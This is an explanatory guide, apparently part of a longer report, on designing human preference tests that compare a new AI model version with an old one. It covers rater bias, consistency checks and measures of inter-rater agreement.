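Agreement was low throughout, and only one of the gains was large. The side-by-side layout improved consistency more clearly. When two Chinese-to-English systems had made the same mistake, translators marked it consistently in both 27% of the time when they worked on one text at a time, and 68% of the time when they saw the texts side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. A tester who shows responses one at a time may therefore penalise one version for a fault that both have.

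Translators also marked more major accuracy errors when working side by side, at least from Chinese to English, where the number rose from 2,120 to 3,027. For English to German it barely changed, from 1,652 to 1,695. Part of the rise came from translators moving errors out of other categories, such as style. But when Song and colleagues checked 50 passages from one system, they found that nobody had marked many of the accuracy errors before. The layout may not explain the whole rise, because the translators marked the single texts in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had already seen the translations once and had another year's experience.

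The three methods agreed on the winner in nine of the ten system pairs, and chance could easily explain the exception. If the tester only needs to know which version is better, ranking gives much the same answer in less than half the time.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a CoMeDi workshop paper, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found less benefit from comparing responses. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 items, each a conversation with two possible responses. The students scored every response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response or neither. Two students judged each item in both ways. The researchers converted the scores into preferences and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was nearly the same for the scores (0.38) and the direct comparisons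 (0.40).

The form of the question affected which items raters disagreed on. Only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one form also did so in the other, so an item that splits raters is not necessarily ambiguous in itself. Individual students also contradicted themselves. Their scores and direct choices gave the same preference only 60% of the time. Some of that may be ordinary inconsistency, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choice only 68% of the time when the question stayed the same.

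Comparing outputs does not reliably make raters agree, but it is still a good default for testing a new version. It directly measures the difference between the two versions, and it is fast if Song and colleagues' results carry over. The tester can use pairwise comparisons with ties for every item and have skilled raters mark errors in the two outputs side by side for a sample of items. Any requirement with an absolute minimum needs its own score or rubric.

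### Order, length, formatting and tone

Raters also react to how a response looks and sounds. If they know which response is new, they may favour it or resist it, so the tester hides the source. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a 2026 study of how models change the certainty of scientific claims, participants compared a human-written finding with a model's rewriting of it, without knowing that a model had written either one. The researchers placed the texts on the left or right at random, shuffled the items, and asked only which text stated the claim more confidently. Hiding the source does not hide a recognisable style, such as the em dashes in OpenAI's GDPval test.

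**Order on the screen.** In PRIMEAPE, raters who did not call a tie chose response A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. They may have favoured the first position, or response A may often have been better. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged responses both alone and in pairs, which helps to separate these explanations. In pairs, they preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first responses were probably better, because the students had also scored them higher when judging them alone, giving top marks to 23% of them and 16% of the second responses.

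Randomising the order separately for each rater and item counters position bias. If raters choose the left-hand response 55% of the time when there is no real difference, a candidate that is always on the left will appear to win 55% of comparisons. With random placement, the bias cancels out over many items and can be measured. For example, a candidate that wins 60% of comparisons on the left and 50% on the right has an overall win rate of 55%, and position accounts for the ten-point gap.

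Speed can create a similar problem. *compar:IA*, a 2026 paper on the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that a faster response may seem more fluent or reliable. Generating all the responses before the test begins avoids this, but speed then needs a separate test if users will notice it.

Mikhailov and colleagues report that people chose the longer response in 60% of comparisons. The longer response may also have been more complete, so this does not prove that people reward length. Blinding cannot help, because raters still see how long each response is. The tester can tell raters that extra length counts only if it is useful, and report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length.

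For example, the candidate might win 65% of 200 pairs in which its response is much longer, but only 50% of 100 pairs in which the two responses are similar in length. It would win 60% overall, and length might explain all of the advantage. But the two groups contain different prompts, so the tester should read the long responses before deciding whether they are padded or thorough. Some public rankings also correct statistically for style.

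The evidence that people prefer headings, bullet points and bold text is weak. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study mainly of automatic judges, two people compared 30 pairs of responses that differed in style. They chose the formatted response in 57% of their verdicts, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the result is compatible with no preference. The much larger set of Arena votes also showed only a small average preference for tables.

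Raters should see each response as it will appear in the product. If the app cannot display bold text, users will see stray asterisks, and raters should see them too. To learn whether the content itself has improved, the tester can show both versions' responses as plain text to a second group of raters.

An assertive tone can hide mistakes. In the most direct test, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 for each type of error. The crowd workers found factual errors in a smaller share of responses than the researchers did, by 5 percentage points for cautious responses, 16 for ordinary ones and 22 for assertive ones. The researchers were not neutral judges, and the models are now obsolete, but the pattern is worrying for anyone testing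 a more confident candidate.

Raters also gave little weight to factual errors in their overall scores and marked responses down far more for refusing to answer. More assertive responses received higher scores, although Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good responses seemed more assertive.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 study, compared people's choices with those of automatic judges. People chose the more flattering response only about half the time, while the automatic judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Testers should not assume that people will always prefer flattery, although an average near 50% can hide a split between raters who like it and raters who don't.

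Testers can remedy misplaced trust by having the facts checked separately. One group checks the facts against sources, ideally from a plain list of the claims so that tone influences them less, and another group judges tone and usefulness. The tester then combines the results by a rule fixed in advance, such as "a letter with the wrong amount cannot win". Separate checking matters most when the candidate is warmer, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate.

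### Instructions, pilots and calibration

Good instructions tell the rater whose needs to consider, what to ignore and when to call a tie. For the tenants' assistant, they could read: "Imagine that you are the tenant. Choose the letter you would rather send. Do not check the law, because someone else is doing that. Choose 'about the same' if you would be equally happy to send either." Two or three worked examples can show how to use the form. One should be a tie, and another should show a short response beating a long one, because raters may otherwise conclude that long responses are supposed to win.

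Raters may never see the instructions if the page hides them. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people judge responses, five with each of four question formats. The definitions of criteria such as honesty appeared only when raters hovered over a small icon. Many raters missed the definitions, and clicking the icon sent raters to the top of the page. In two of the formats, raters had to keep scrolling back to the text they were judging.

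The researchers then redesigned one format, adding an introductory page, definitions that opened with a click and a text that stayed in view. Five new raters chose the middle of the scale 33 times, while the five who had used the old design chose it 59 times. The groups were too small to show that the redesign caused the change, and two of the new raters still had trouble finding the definitions. But watching a few people use the form takes little effort and can reveal such problems before hundreds of raters encounter them.

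A pilot, or small trial run of the test, can also reveal unclear questions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that much apparent disagreement is noise from ambiguous instructions, fatigue and mistakes, and that careful procedure can reduce it. They recommend short sessions, practice rounds with feedback and a pilot in which the tester examines each disagreement. If raters in a pilot disagree about eight letters, five of the disagreements might be over whether a missing address counts as an error, which one more sentence in the instructions would settle. The other three might be between people who prefer firm letters and people who prefer friendly ones, and the instructions should not try to settle those.

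Kraus and Kroll applied their advice in a study where they recruited 86 people to judge whether questions put to an AI system called for personal opinions or values. Everyone received definitions, an example and a practice question, and the researchers excluded six people who failed a control question. Agreement among the other 80 was still low, with an alpha of 0.21. Kraus and Kroll would expect this, because people's beliefs affect what they regard as a matter of opinion. But the study had no comparison group with careless instructions, so it does not show how much noise the procedure removed. It also does not show how much of the remaining disagreement was stable.

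In a calibration round before the real test, raters judge the same few items, compare their answers and discuss the differences. The tester then finalises the instructions and discards the practice results. Mikhailov and colleagues trained their raters more strictly. Each rater completed five examples and could start only after the project lead had checked that they understood the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev trained their students for an hour but left "quality" undefined so that the students could apply their own ideas of it.

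Training raters to agree can destroy the information the tester wants. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who classified television programmes by violence. To get high agreement, they wrote such rigid definitions that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. The coders agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted.

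The same could happen with the tenants' letters. If the trainer tells everyone that a friendly letter is better, agreement will rise and the friendly candidate will win, but the result will measure the trainer's taste. During calibration, the trainer should therefore seek agreement on the meaning of the question and on facts, such as whether a letter includes a payment date. On matters of taste, the trainer can explain the choice without suggesting an answer. For some tasks, the tester can also let raters mark several answers as acceptable.

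### Careless raters and raters who use AI

An attention check is an item that tells the rater which answer to choose. *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, a 2026 study in which people labelled posts about well-being, put three such checks in every set of 30 posts and discarded the answers of anyone who failed two of them. With five possible labels, a person clicking at random would have a 20% chance of passing each check and about a 10% chance of passing at least two, which would keep their answers in the data. A careful rater who slips on 5% of checks would have their answers discarded less than 1% of the time.

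Known-answer items test whether raters can do the task and whether they are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues used responses to different prompts as known-answer items, and raters scored them below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. A letter with an obviously wrong amount would test whether raters marking errors notice it. The right answer must not depend on taste. If the tester excludes everyone who prefers the curt letter, the remaining raters will agree more only because the tester removed those who disagreed.

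The tester should decide the rules for excluding raters before seeing the results, because it is easy to find fault with raters who gave an unwelcome answer. *From 'May' to 'Is'* excluded nine people under rules set in advance. Five had failed the attention check, three had spent too long away from the page, and one had quickly given the same answer throughout.

Raters who consult a chatbot are harder to catch, and they can change the result. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave some of their 410 raters an AI system's suggested answers to subjective questions. The suggestions made the raters more confident but no faster, and the raters followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of answers. A tester whose raters ask a chatbot which response is better will partly measure the chatbot's preferences.

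*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-written ones. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 researchers. A pairwise comparison is often just one click, so there may be no style to examine. Asking raters for a one-sentence reason on a few items gives the tester some writing to check, though a suspicious style does not prove that AI wrote it.

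Attention checks will not stop a capable AI system. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of these checks. The experiment did not measure how often this happens in real surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which researchers looked for AI-completed surveys in practice. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online tasks. The lead author attributes the flagged answers to simple automated scripts because they were so poor.

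Prolific, a company that recruits online raters, paid for that study and developed the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because the company has not shared the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, object in *Reply to Westwood* that he withheld his own code. More usefully, they argue that a person who asks a chatbot for help is a different problem from an AI agent that has to maintain a believable account over many surveys. Prolific checked its tool on surveys that chatbots had completed from start to finish, so the low rate may not include people who consult a chatbot in another window and click the answer themselves.

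Human fraud may be more common than either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who trade worker accounts and take surveys in a language they barely understand. A short reading test would exclude some of them, and verifying account holders' identities makes it harder to pose as someone else.

In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, the researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known AI agents that operate a web browser, and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item. A rater could still photograph the screen with a phone. For an important release, the tester can have people similar to the online raters do a few hundred of the comparisons in a supervised room. If the candidate wins 52% of the supervised comparisons and 65% of the online ones, the tester should investigate the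 online answers before using them.

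## When the same rater gives different answers

Even a careful rater with clear instructions can be inconsistent. Researchers usually measure this with a retest, in which the same people judge some of the same items again.

### Building a retest

Suppose 60 raters each compare 40 pairs of responses from the tenants' assistant. At least three days later, they return to judge 20 pairs, ten of which they have judged before. A computer picks these ten at random from all the pairs that rater judged, including ties. If the tester repeated only the pairs with surprising answers, the retest would exaggerate the inconsistency, because some of those answers arose by chance and probably would not recur.

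The tester reuses the stored responses, since the model may generate different ones if it runs the same prompt again. The tester doesn't show raters their earlier answers or tell them which pairs are repeats. The delay makes raters less likely to remember what they chose. A delay of several months would make this even less likely, but more raters would have really changed their minds by then.

When a rater sees a pair again, the response that was on the left is now on the right. Without this reversal, a rater who always clicks on the left would pick the same response both times and look perfectly consistent. A tester who reverses only half of the repeats can also measure the effect of position. If raters choose the same response again 75% of the time in the original order and 65% in the reversed order, position explains some of the changes.

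A retest can be cheap. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between if the retest has to happen in the same session. In the paper's example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The paper also recommends 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is consistent with 5% to 8% only if each rater judges about 200 to 400 items. When raters judge fewer, the tester can combine their repeats to measure average consistency. The 600 repeats in the example above would measure it to within about four percentage points.

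Even 20 repeated items are weak evidence about one rater. Suppose ordinary raters repeat their choice 68% of the time, and the tester excludes anyone who repeats it on ten or fewer of the 20 items. This rule would exclude about 7% of ordinary raters and only 59% of people who click at random.

### How often people change their answers

The 68% figure comes from the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 pairs. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when their first answer had been "much better", compared with 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better". People may be more consistent about strong preferences, but chance could easily produce a gap this large with so few answers. The overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points.

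The researchers had also selected pairs in which the two responses differed substantially. Two versions of one model often differ less, so people comparing them may be even less consistent. Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers left them out when they tested a model that predicts people's choices. A tester comparing two versions can rarely leave them out, because slight preferences may be most of the evidence.

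In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger retest, on moral choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions within two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the characteristics randomised each time.

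Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, an average of 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer. People were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less so when the characteristics were more evenly divided. They also changed their answers more often when they took longer to decide.

The two studies measured different things, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the result of the memory study, which looks much worse. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, two of her answers chosen at random will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The least consistent answers about kidneys were therefore roughly as unstable as the preferences between responses. The true instability could be higher, because only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention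 checks completed three sessions, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

A changed answer is not always a mistake. Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on the characteristic that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers often cannot tell these explanations apart from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

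The direction of the changes can also help explain them. If 24 raters change their minds about a pair of letters and 20 of them switch from the long letter to the short one, random slips are an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the raters found the long letter charming at first but tiresome when they read it again. In that case, the second answer may better predict what regular users will want.

Raters repeat some judgements more consistently. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to score how similar two responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs again with the order reversed. The new score matched the old one exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never differed by more than one point. Different raters were within one point of each other on overall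 similarity only 78% of the time, so the scale's small range alone does not explain the consistency. However, the repeats came in the same session, sometimes after only 12 other items, so some raters may have remembered their scores. Similarity may also be easier to judge consistently than preference, because the rater doesn't have to decide whether firmness matters more than warmth.

People's general wishes can appear even more stable. In 2023, participants in the PRISM study described in a few sentences how they wanted AI to behave. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 of them their own statements 22 months later, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence of stability than a blind retest would give, because it is easy to agree with one's own words. Nearly half also edited their statements, although most of the edits were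 small.

The same people were less consistent about particular conversations. They talked to four models at once, ranked them, and scored each one from 0 to 100. The model they scored highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, even though they gave both answers in the same sitting. A tester therefore can't replace comparisons with a list of what users say they want. Someone may want "honest but kind" responses for years and still be unsure which of two letters better fits that description.

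### What inconsistency does to a win rate

A simple model shows how much damage this inconsistency could do. Assume that every rater really prefers one of the two responses but gives the wrong answer with probability e, at random. The errors are independent and equally likely whichever response the rater prefers. Two answers to the same item match if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

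The solution is e = 0.2, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. One answer in five is wrong, but nearly one in three changes on a retest because an error in either session alone produces a mismatch.

Now suppose that 60% of raters really prefer the candidate. It gets 80% of the votes from people who prefer it and 20% from people who don't, so its observed win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The true preference of 60–40 appears as 56–44. The same calculation for other levels of consistency gives:

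| Answers that match on a retest | Error rate per answer | How a true 60–40 preference appears |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% (slight preferences in the memory study) | 29% | 54–46 |
| 68.0% (all its preferences) | 20% | 56–44 |
| 73.9% (strong preferences) | 15% | 57–43 |
| 90% | 5% | 59–41 |

Adding raters does not restore the missing four points, and the reduced lead takes more ratings to detect.

Errors of this kind never turn a true majority into an expected minority, but they can still change a release decision. If the candidate has to be better than the old version, noise makes a good candidate more likely to fail. If it only has to be no more than a stated margin worse, noise can help a bad candidate pass. Suppose the lowest acceptable win rate is 45%, 42% of raters truly prefer the candidate, and each rater has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer. The expected win rate would be 0.42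 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 45.2%, just above the limit. Careless raters make any two versions look more alike, so a tester who wants to show that a candidate is no worse should first show that the raters can detect a difference.

The model's assumptions often fail. The first is that every changed answer is a switch to the other side. In the memory study, all 75 first answers named a side, but participants could also answer "about the same". Someone who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counted as inconsistent, just like someone who switched to B. Such small changes may be common. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of responses, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. If the same share applied to the 24 changed answers in the memory study, about 15 would be changes to a tie. People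 would then have picked the same side in 51 of the other 60 cases, or 85%, which implies an error rate of only 8%.

The model also assumes that every item is equally hard. Raters might instead be certain about 36% of the items and choose at random on the other 64% because they are indifferent. Their answers would still match 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but they would have no true preference on most items, so the right answer for those would be a tie.

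Errors may not be symmetric either. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer the candidate, but mistakenly choose the old version 10% of the time, while those who prefer the old version mistakenly choose the candidate 30% of the time, perhaps because its longer responses look impressive at a glance. The observed win rate would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. Here inconsistency exaggerates the candidate's lead, so adjusting the result upwards would make it less accurate.

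A rater's errors are not always independent, because she can repeat a misunderstanding or remember her first answer. High agreement on a retest therefore does not show that the answers are right.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the memory study's margin of error means that an observed 56% could correspond to a true preference anywhere from about 58% to 66%. The tester should report the observed win rate as the result and use the correction only to judge how far inconsistent answers might have moved it toward 50%.

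### Circular preferences

A tester who cannot bring the raters back can look for circular preferences, where someone prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposed this as a measure of consistency that needs only one session. Retests take time and money, and raters may become tired or careless when they judge old items again. The check requires three responses to each prompt, so a tester with two versions has to add another response, such as a second one from the old version.

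Random answers pass this check surprisingly often. Without ties there are eight ways to answer the three questions, and only two are circular, so a person clicking at random is consistent 75% of the time. With ties there are 27 ways, of which 13 are consistent, or 48%. To allow for chance, Amidei uses the formula behind Cohen's kappa:

(observed consistency − chance consistency) ÷ (1 − chance consistency)

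A rater who is consistent on 80% of the sets of three gets (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ 0.52 = 0.62 if ties are allowed, but only (0.80 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = 0.20 if they are not. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable without ties.

Under the error model above, the check is weak in that case. A rater who gets each comparison wrong 20% of the time will give circular answers on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the sets, compared with 25% for someone clicking at random. Over ten sets, the expected numbers are 1.6 and 2.5, which are too close to tell the two raters apart. On a retest, the same two raters would change 32% and 50% of their answers.

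Allowing ties creates a different problem. A rater may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet find A slightly better than C. The formula treats this as inconsistent, but two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

A vague question can also lead to circular answers. Someone asked which letter is "better" might prefer A to B because it is firmer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is more polite. As Amidei acknowledges, the check works poorly when raters can switch criteria like this. If many raters give circular answers about the same three letters, the tester should look at the wording before blaming the raters. The check is still useful when the test already includes three or more versions, because it then requires nothing extra.

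### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a rater who answers inconsistently may have no preference, whereas we have so far treated inconsistent answers as slips by raters who do have one. They focus on the ratings that developers use to train models, but apply the argument to evaluation too. They draw on decades of research into opinion surveys, including a 1964 study by Converse in which many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time.

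One classification divides answers into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer that a rater with no opinion gives because the task requires one. A rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may differ next time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing form or a response that the rater didn't read. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values and tends to stay the same after a delay or a change of wording.

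To illustrate these, the researchers searched the PRISM data for people who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with at least 15 points between the scores. They found 44 cases and classified them by reading them:

| Kind of answer | Example, with one person's scores out of 100 | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude the answers or give them less weight |
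| Constructed preference | A neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a more precise question |
| Measurement artifact | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A response agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Keep the answers |

The researchers chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes does not apply to ratings in general. They acknowledge that the sample cannot show how common each kind is. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. For example, they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes largely because they think nobody has real preferences about greetings.

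Part of the variation may come from how PRISM collected scores. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number, and often scored several responses together. The same greeting could therefore score lower beside three better responses than beside three worse ones. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the alternative is always the same.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts would be. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers used three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

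That answer is hard to defend, but the two prompts may not be quite equivalent. Raters scored the first 15 points higher on average, which suggests that many of them saw the same difference. For a simpler pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of the score differences exceeded 30 points. Before trying two wordings of a question, a tester should have several people confirm that both wordings mean the same thing.

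The paper claims that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but it uses "inconsistent" in a different sense. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's scores. Someone who scores every privacy prompt near 90 will usually count as consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a mild question and 90 to a dangerous one may count as inconsistent, even though this could be the more careful rater.

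The raters this measure classed as more consistent also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the others therefore removed many of the more lenient raters, so it is not surprising that some verdicts changed. In a simulation with panels of five, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half and on 11 when it came from the less consistent half. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the remaining raters were right.

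The researchers also consider several objections, including that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, so better quality control would remove it. They reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and content of the prompt. This does not rule out inattention, since people who pass occasional checks can still lose interest, most likely when the prompt is dull, such as a greeting.

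Another objection is that statistical models can already handle unreliable raters, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each person. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data but argue that different causes need different remedies. This is their most useful point for a tester, who can't tell from an estimated error rate of 20% whether to rewrite the question, add a tie option or recruit other people. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency, but this argument is weaker because it depends on the measure based on themes.

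The third objection is that inconsistencies average out over many ratings. The researchers reply that systematic effects, such as a reaction to particular words, do not. The 60–40 example supports them more strongly than they claim, because even purely random errors move a win rate toward 50%, however many ratings are collected. This may be tolerable when choosing between two versions, since the better one still tends to win. It matters more when the pass criterion depends on the size of the lead.

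None of this justifies removing every inconsistent rater. The researchers found no separate group of bad raters in PluriHarms, and characteristics such as age, income and politics barely predicted who would be inconsistent. They also leave open whether removing such raters would produce better models. Someone who changes her mind about two similar letters may be accurately reporting that she has little preference between them. A tester can exclude only people who fail checks with a known answer, and calculate the win rate with and without the least consistent raters. If the candidate wins 57% with everyone and 51% without them, the tester should find out what those raters liked about the candidate before deciding whose answers to use.

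## When raters disagree with one another

The choice of raters can change which version wins a test. Suppose that 64% of tenants under 40 prefer the candidate's letters, but only 44% of older tenants do. A panel with equal numbers from both age groups gives a win rate of 54%. The true win rate among the assistant's users is 60% if 80% of them are under 40, but 48% if 80% are older, in which case the old version is the better choice.

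### Whom to ask

Experts are good raters for questions that few people can answer, such as whether a letter gives the right legal deadline. They are a poor guide to what other people will like. For example, a lawyer may prefer a letter that cites three laws, even though a tenant would be embarrassed to send it.

A product's intended users can judge whether they understand a response and would act on it, but they often can't tell whether it is correct. A representative sample of the public is useful for learning what people in general find acceptable, but it includes many people who will never use the product and only a few from any small group.

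Crowd workers are quick to recruit and can answer questions that need no special knowledge, such as which of two letters is clearer. They may differ from users in age and experience with computers, so the tester should compare the two groups before relying on the result.

Experts and crowds can judge the same responses very differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe response. They then removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because it was suspiciously fast, leaving 104. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label.

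The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. The experts write the safety guidelines, so they probably noticed violations that the crowd missed. They may also have applied rules that most people find too strict.

Part of the gap may come from the majority rule. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters called unsafe would still count as safe. A tester looking for harm could instead have an expert examine every response that at least a quarter of the raters call unsafe.

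### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Suppose Ana and Ben compare the same 100 pairs of letters, and each of them chooses the candidate 80 times.

| | Ben chooses the candidate | Ben chooses the old version |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses the candidate** | 67 | 13 |
| **Ana chooses the old version** | 13 | 7 |

They agree on 67 + 7 = 74 pairs. That sounds good, but two people who chose the candidate 80% of the time without reading anything would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

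κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana and Ben this is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It also gives about 0.19 here. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if each judges only some of the items. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, a variant called Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone judges every item, and alpha when raters judge different items.

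Alpha can also treat a small difference on a scale as less serious than a large one. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people score a university chatbot's responses for correctness from 0 to 2. Alpha was 0.69, but Fleiss' kappa for the same scores was only 0.52, because kappa counts a 1 and a 2 as complete disagreement. Testers should therefore name the coefficient they used when they report agreement.

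**A low kappa does not prove that the raters are bad.** Suppose two raters each recognise the better letter 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of the items. If each version is better on half of the items, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If the candidate is better on 95% of the items, each rater chooses it 86% of the time, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25. The raters are equally good in both tests, but a rule that rejected any test with a kappa below 0.6 would reject the one with the clearer winner.

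Kappa will also be low if careful raters want different things. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that agreement coefficients don't separate unreliable raters from ambiguous items.

A high kappa does not prove that the question is a good one. If the instructions told raters to choose whichever letter was longer, kappa would be close to 1, but the test would measure length. It is best to report kappa with the raw agreement and each version's share of the choices, so that readers can see why kappa is high or low.

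### Differences between groups and within them

Two large collections of ratings suggest that a few raters from each group would not represent the rest of their group well, even if people from different groups judge responses differently.

The first is DICES, whose 104 remaining raters came from several ethnic and age groups. The second is *D3CODE*, for which Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 English-language social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

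In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) analysed both collections. For each group, they calculated alpha among its members and a similar coefficient for the group's agreement with everyone else. A group with a distinctive shared view should score high on the first and low on the second.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| DICES: women | 0.160 | 0.175 |
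| DICES: White men | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| DICES: Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 |
| D3CODE: North America | 0.143 | 0.110 |
| D3CODE: Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 |
| D3CODE: Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 |
| D3CODE: China and its neighbours, over 50 | 0.137 | 0.061 |

Agreement was low everywhere. In DICES, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". With those shares, an alpha of 0.17 means two raters gave the same verdict about 57% of the time, compared with 48% by chance. In most groups, people agreed with one another little more than with outsiders, and Asian women agreed with one another less than with outsiders. Davani and colleagues also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Alpha within those groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, so people with similar values did not reliably agree either.

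Both collections contain unusually divisive material. The DICES conversations were deliberately provocative, and half of the D3CODE comments were chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them. Raters would probably agree more about ordinary responses.

Some differences between groups seem to be real. To check, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details at random and counted how often the shuffled groups produced a result as extreme as the real one. In DICES, neither gender nor age had a clear effect alone, but White men stood out, largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". A tester who compared only men with women would have missed this. But testing many combinations also produces false positives, and only two of the DICES results on this measure remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number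 of comparisons.

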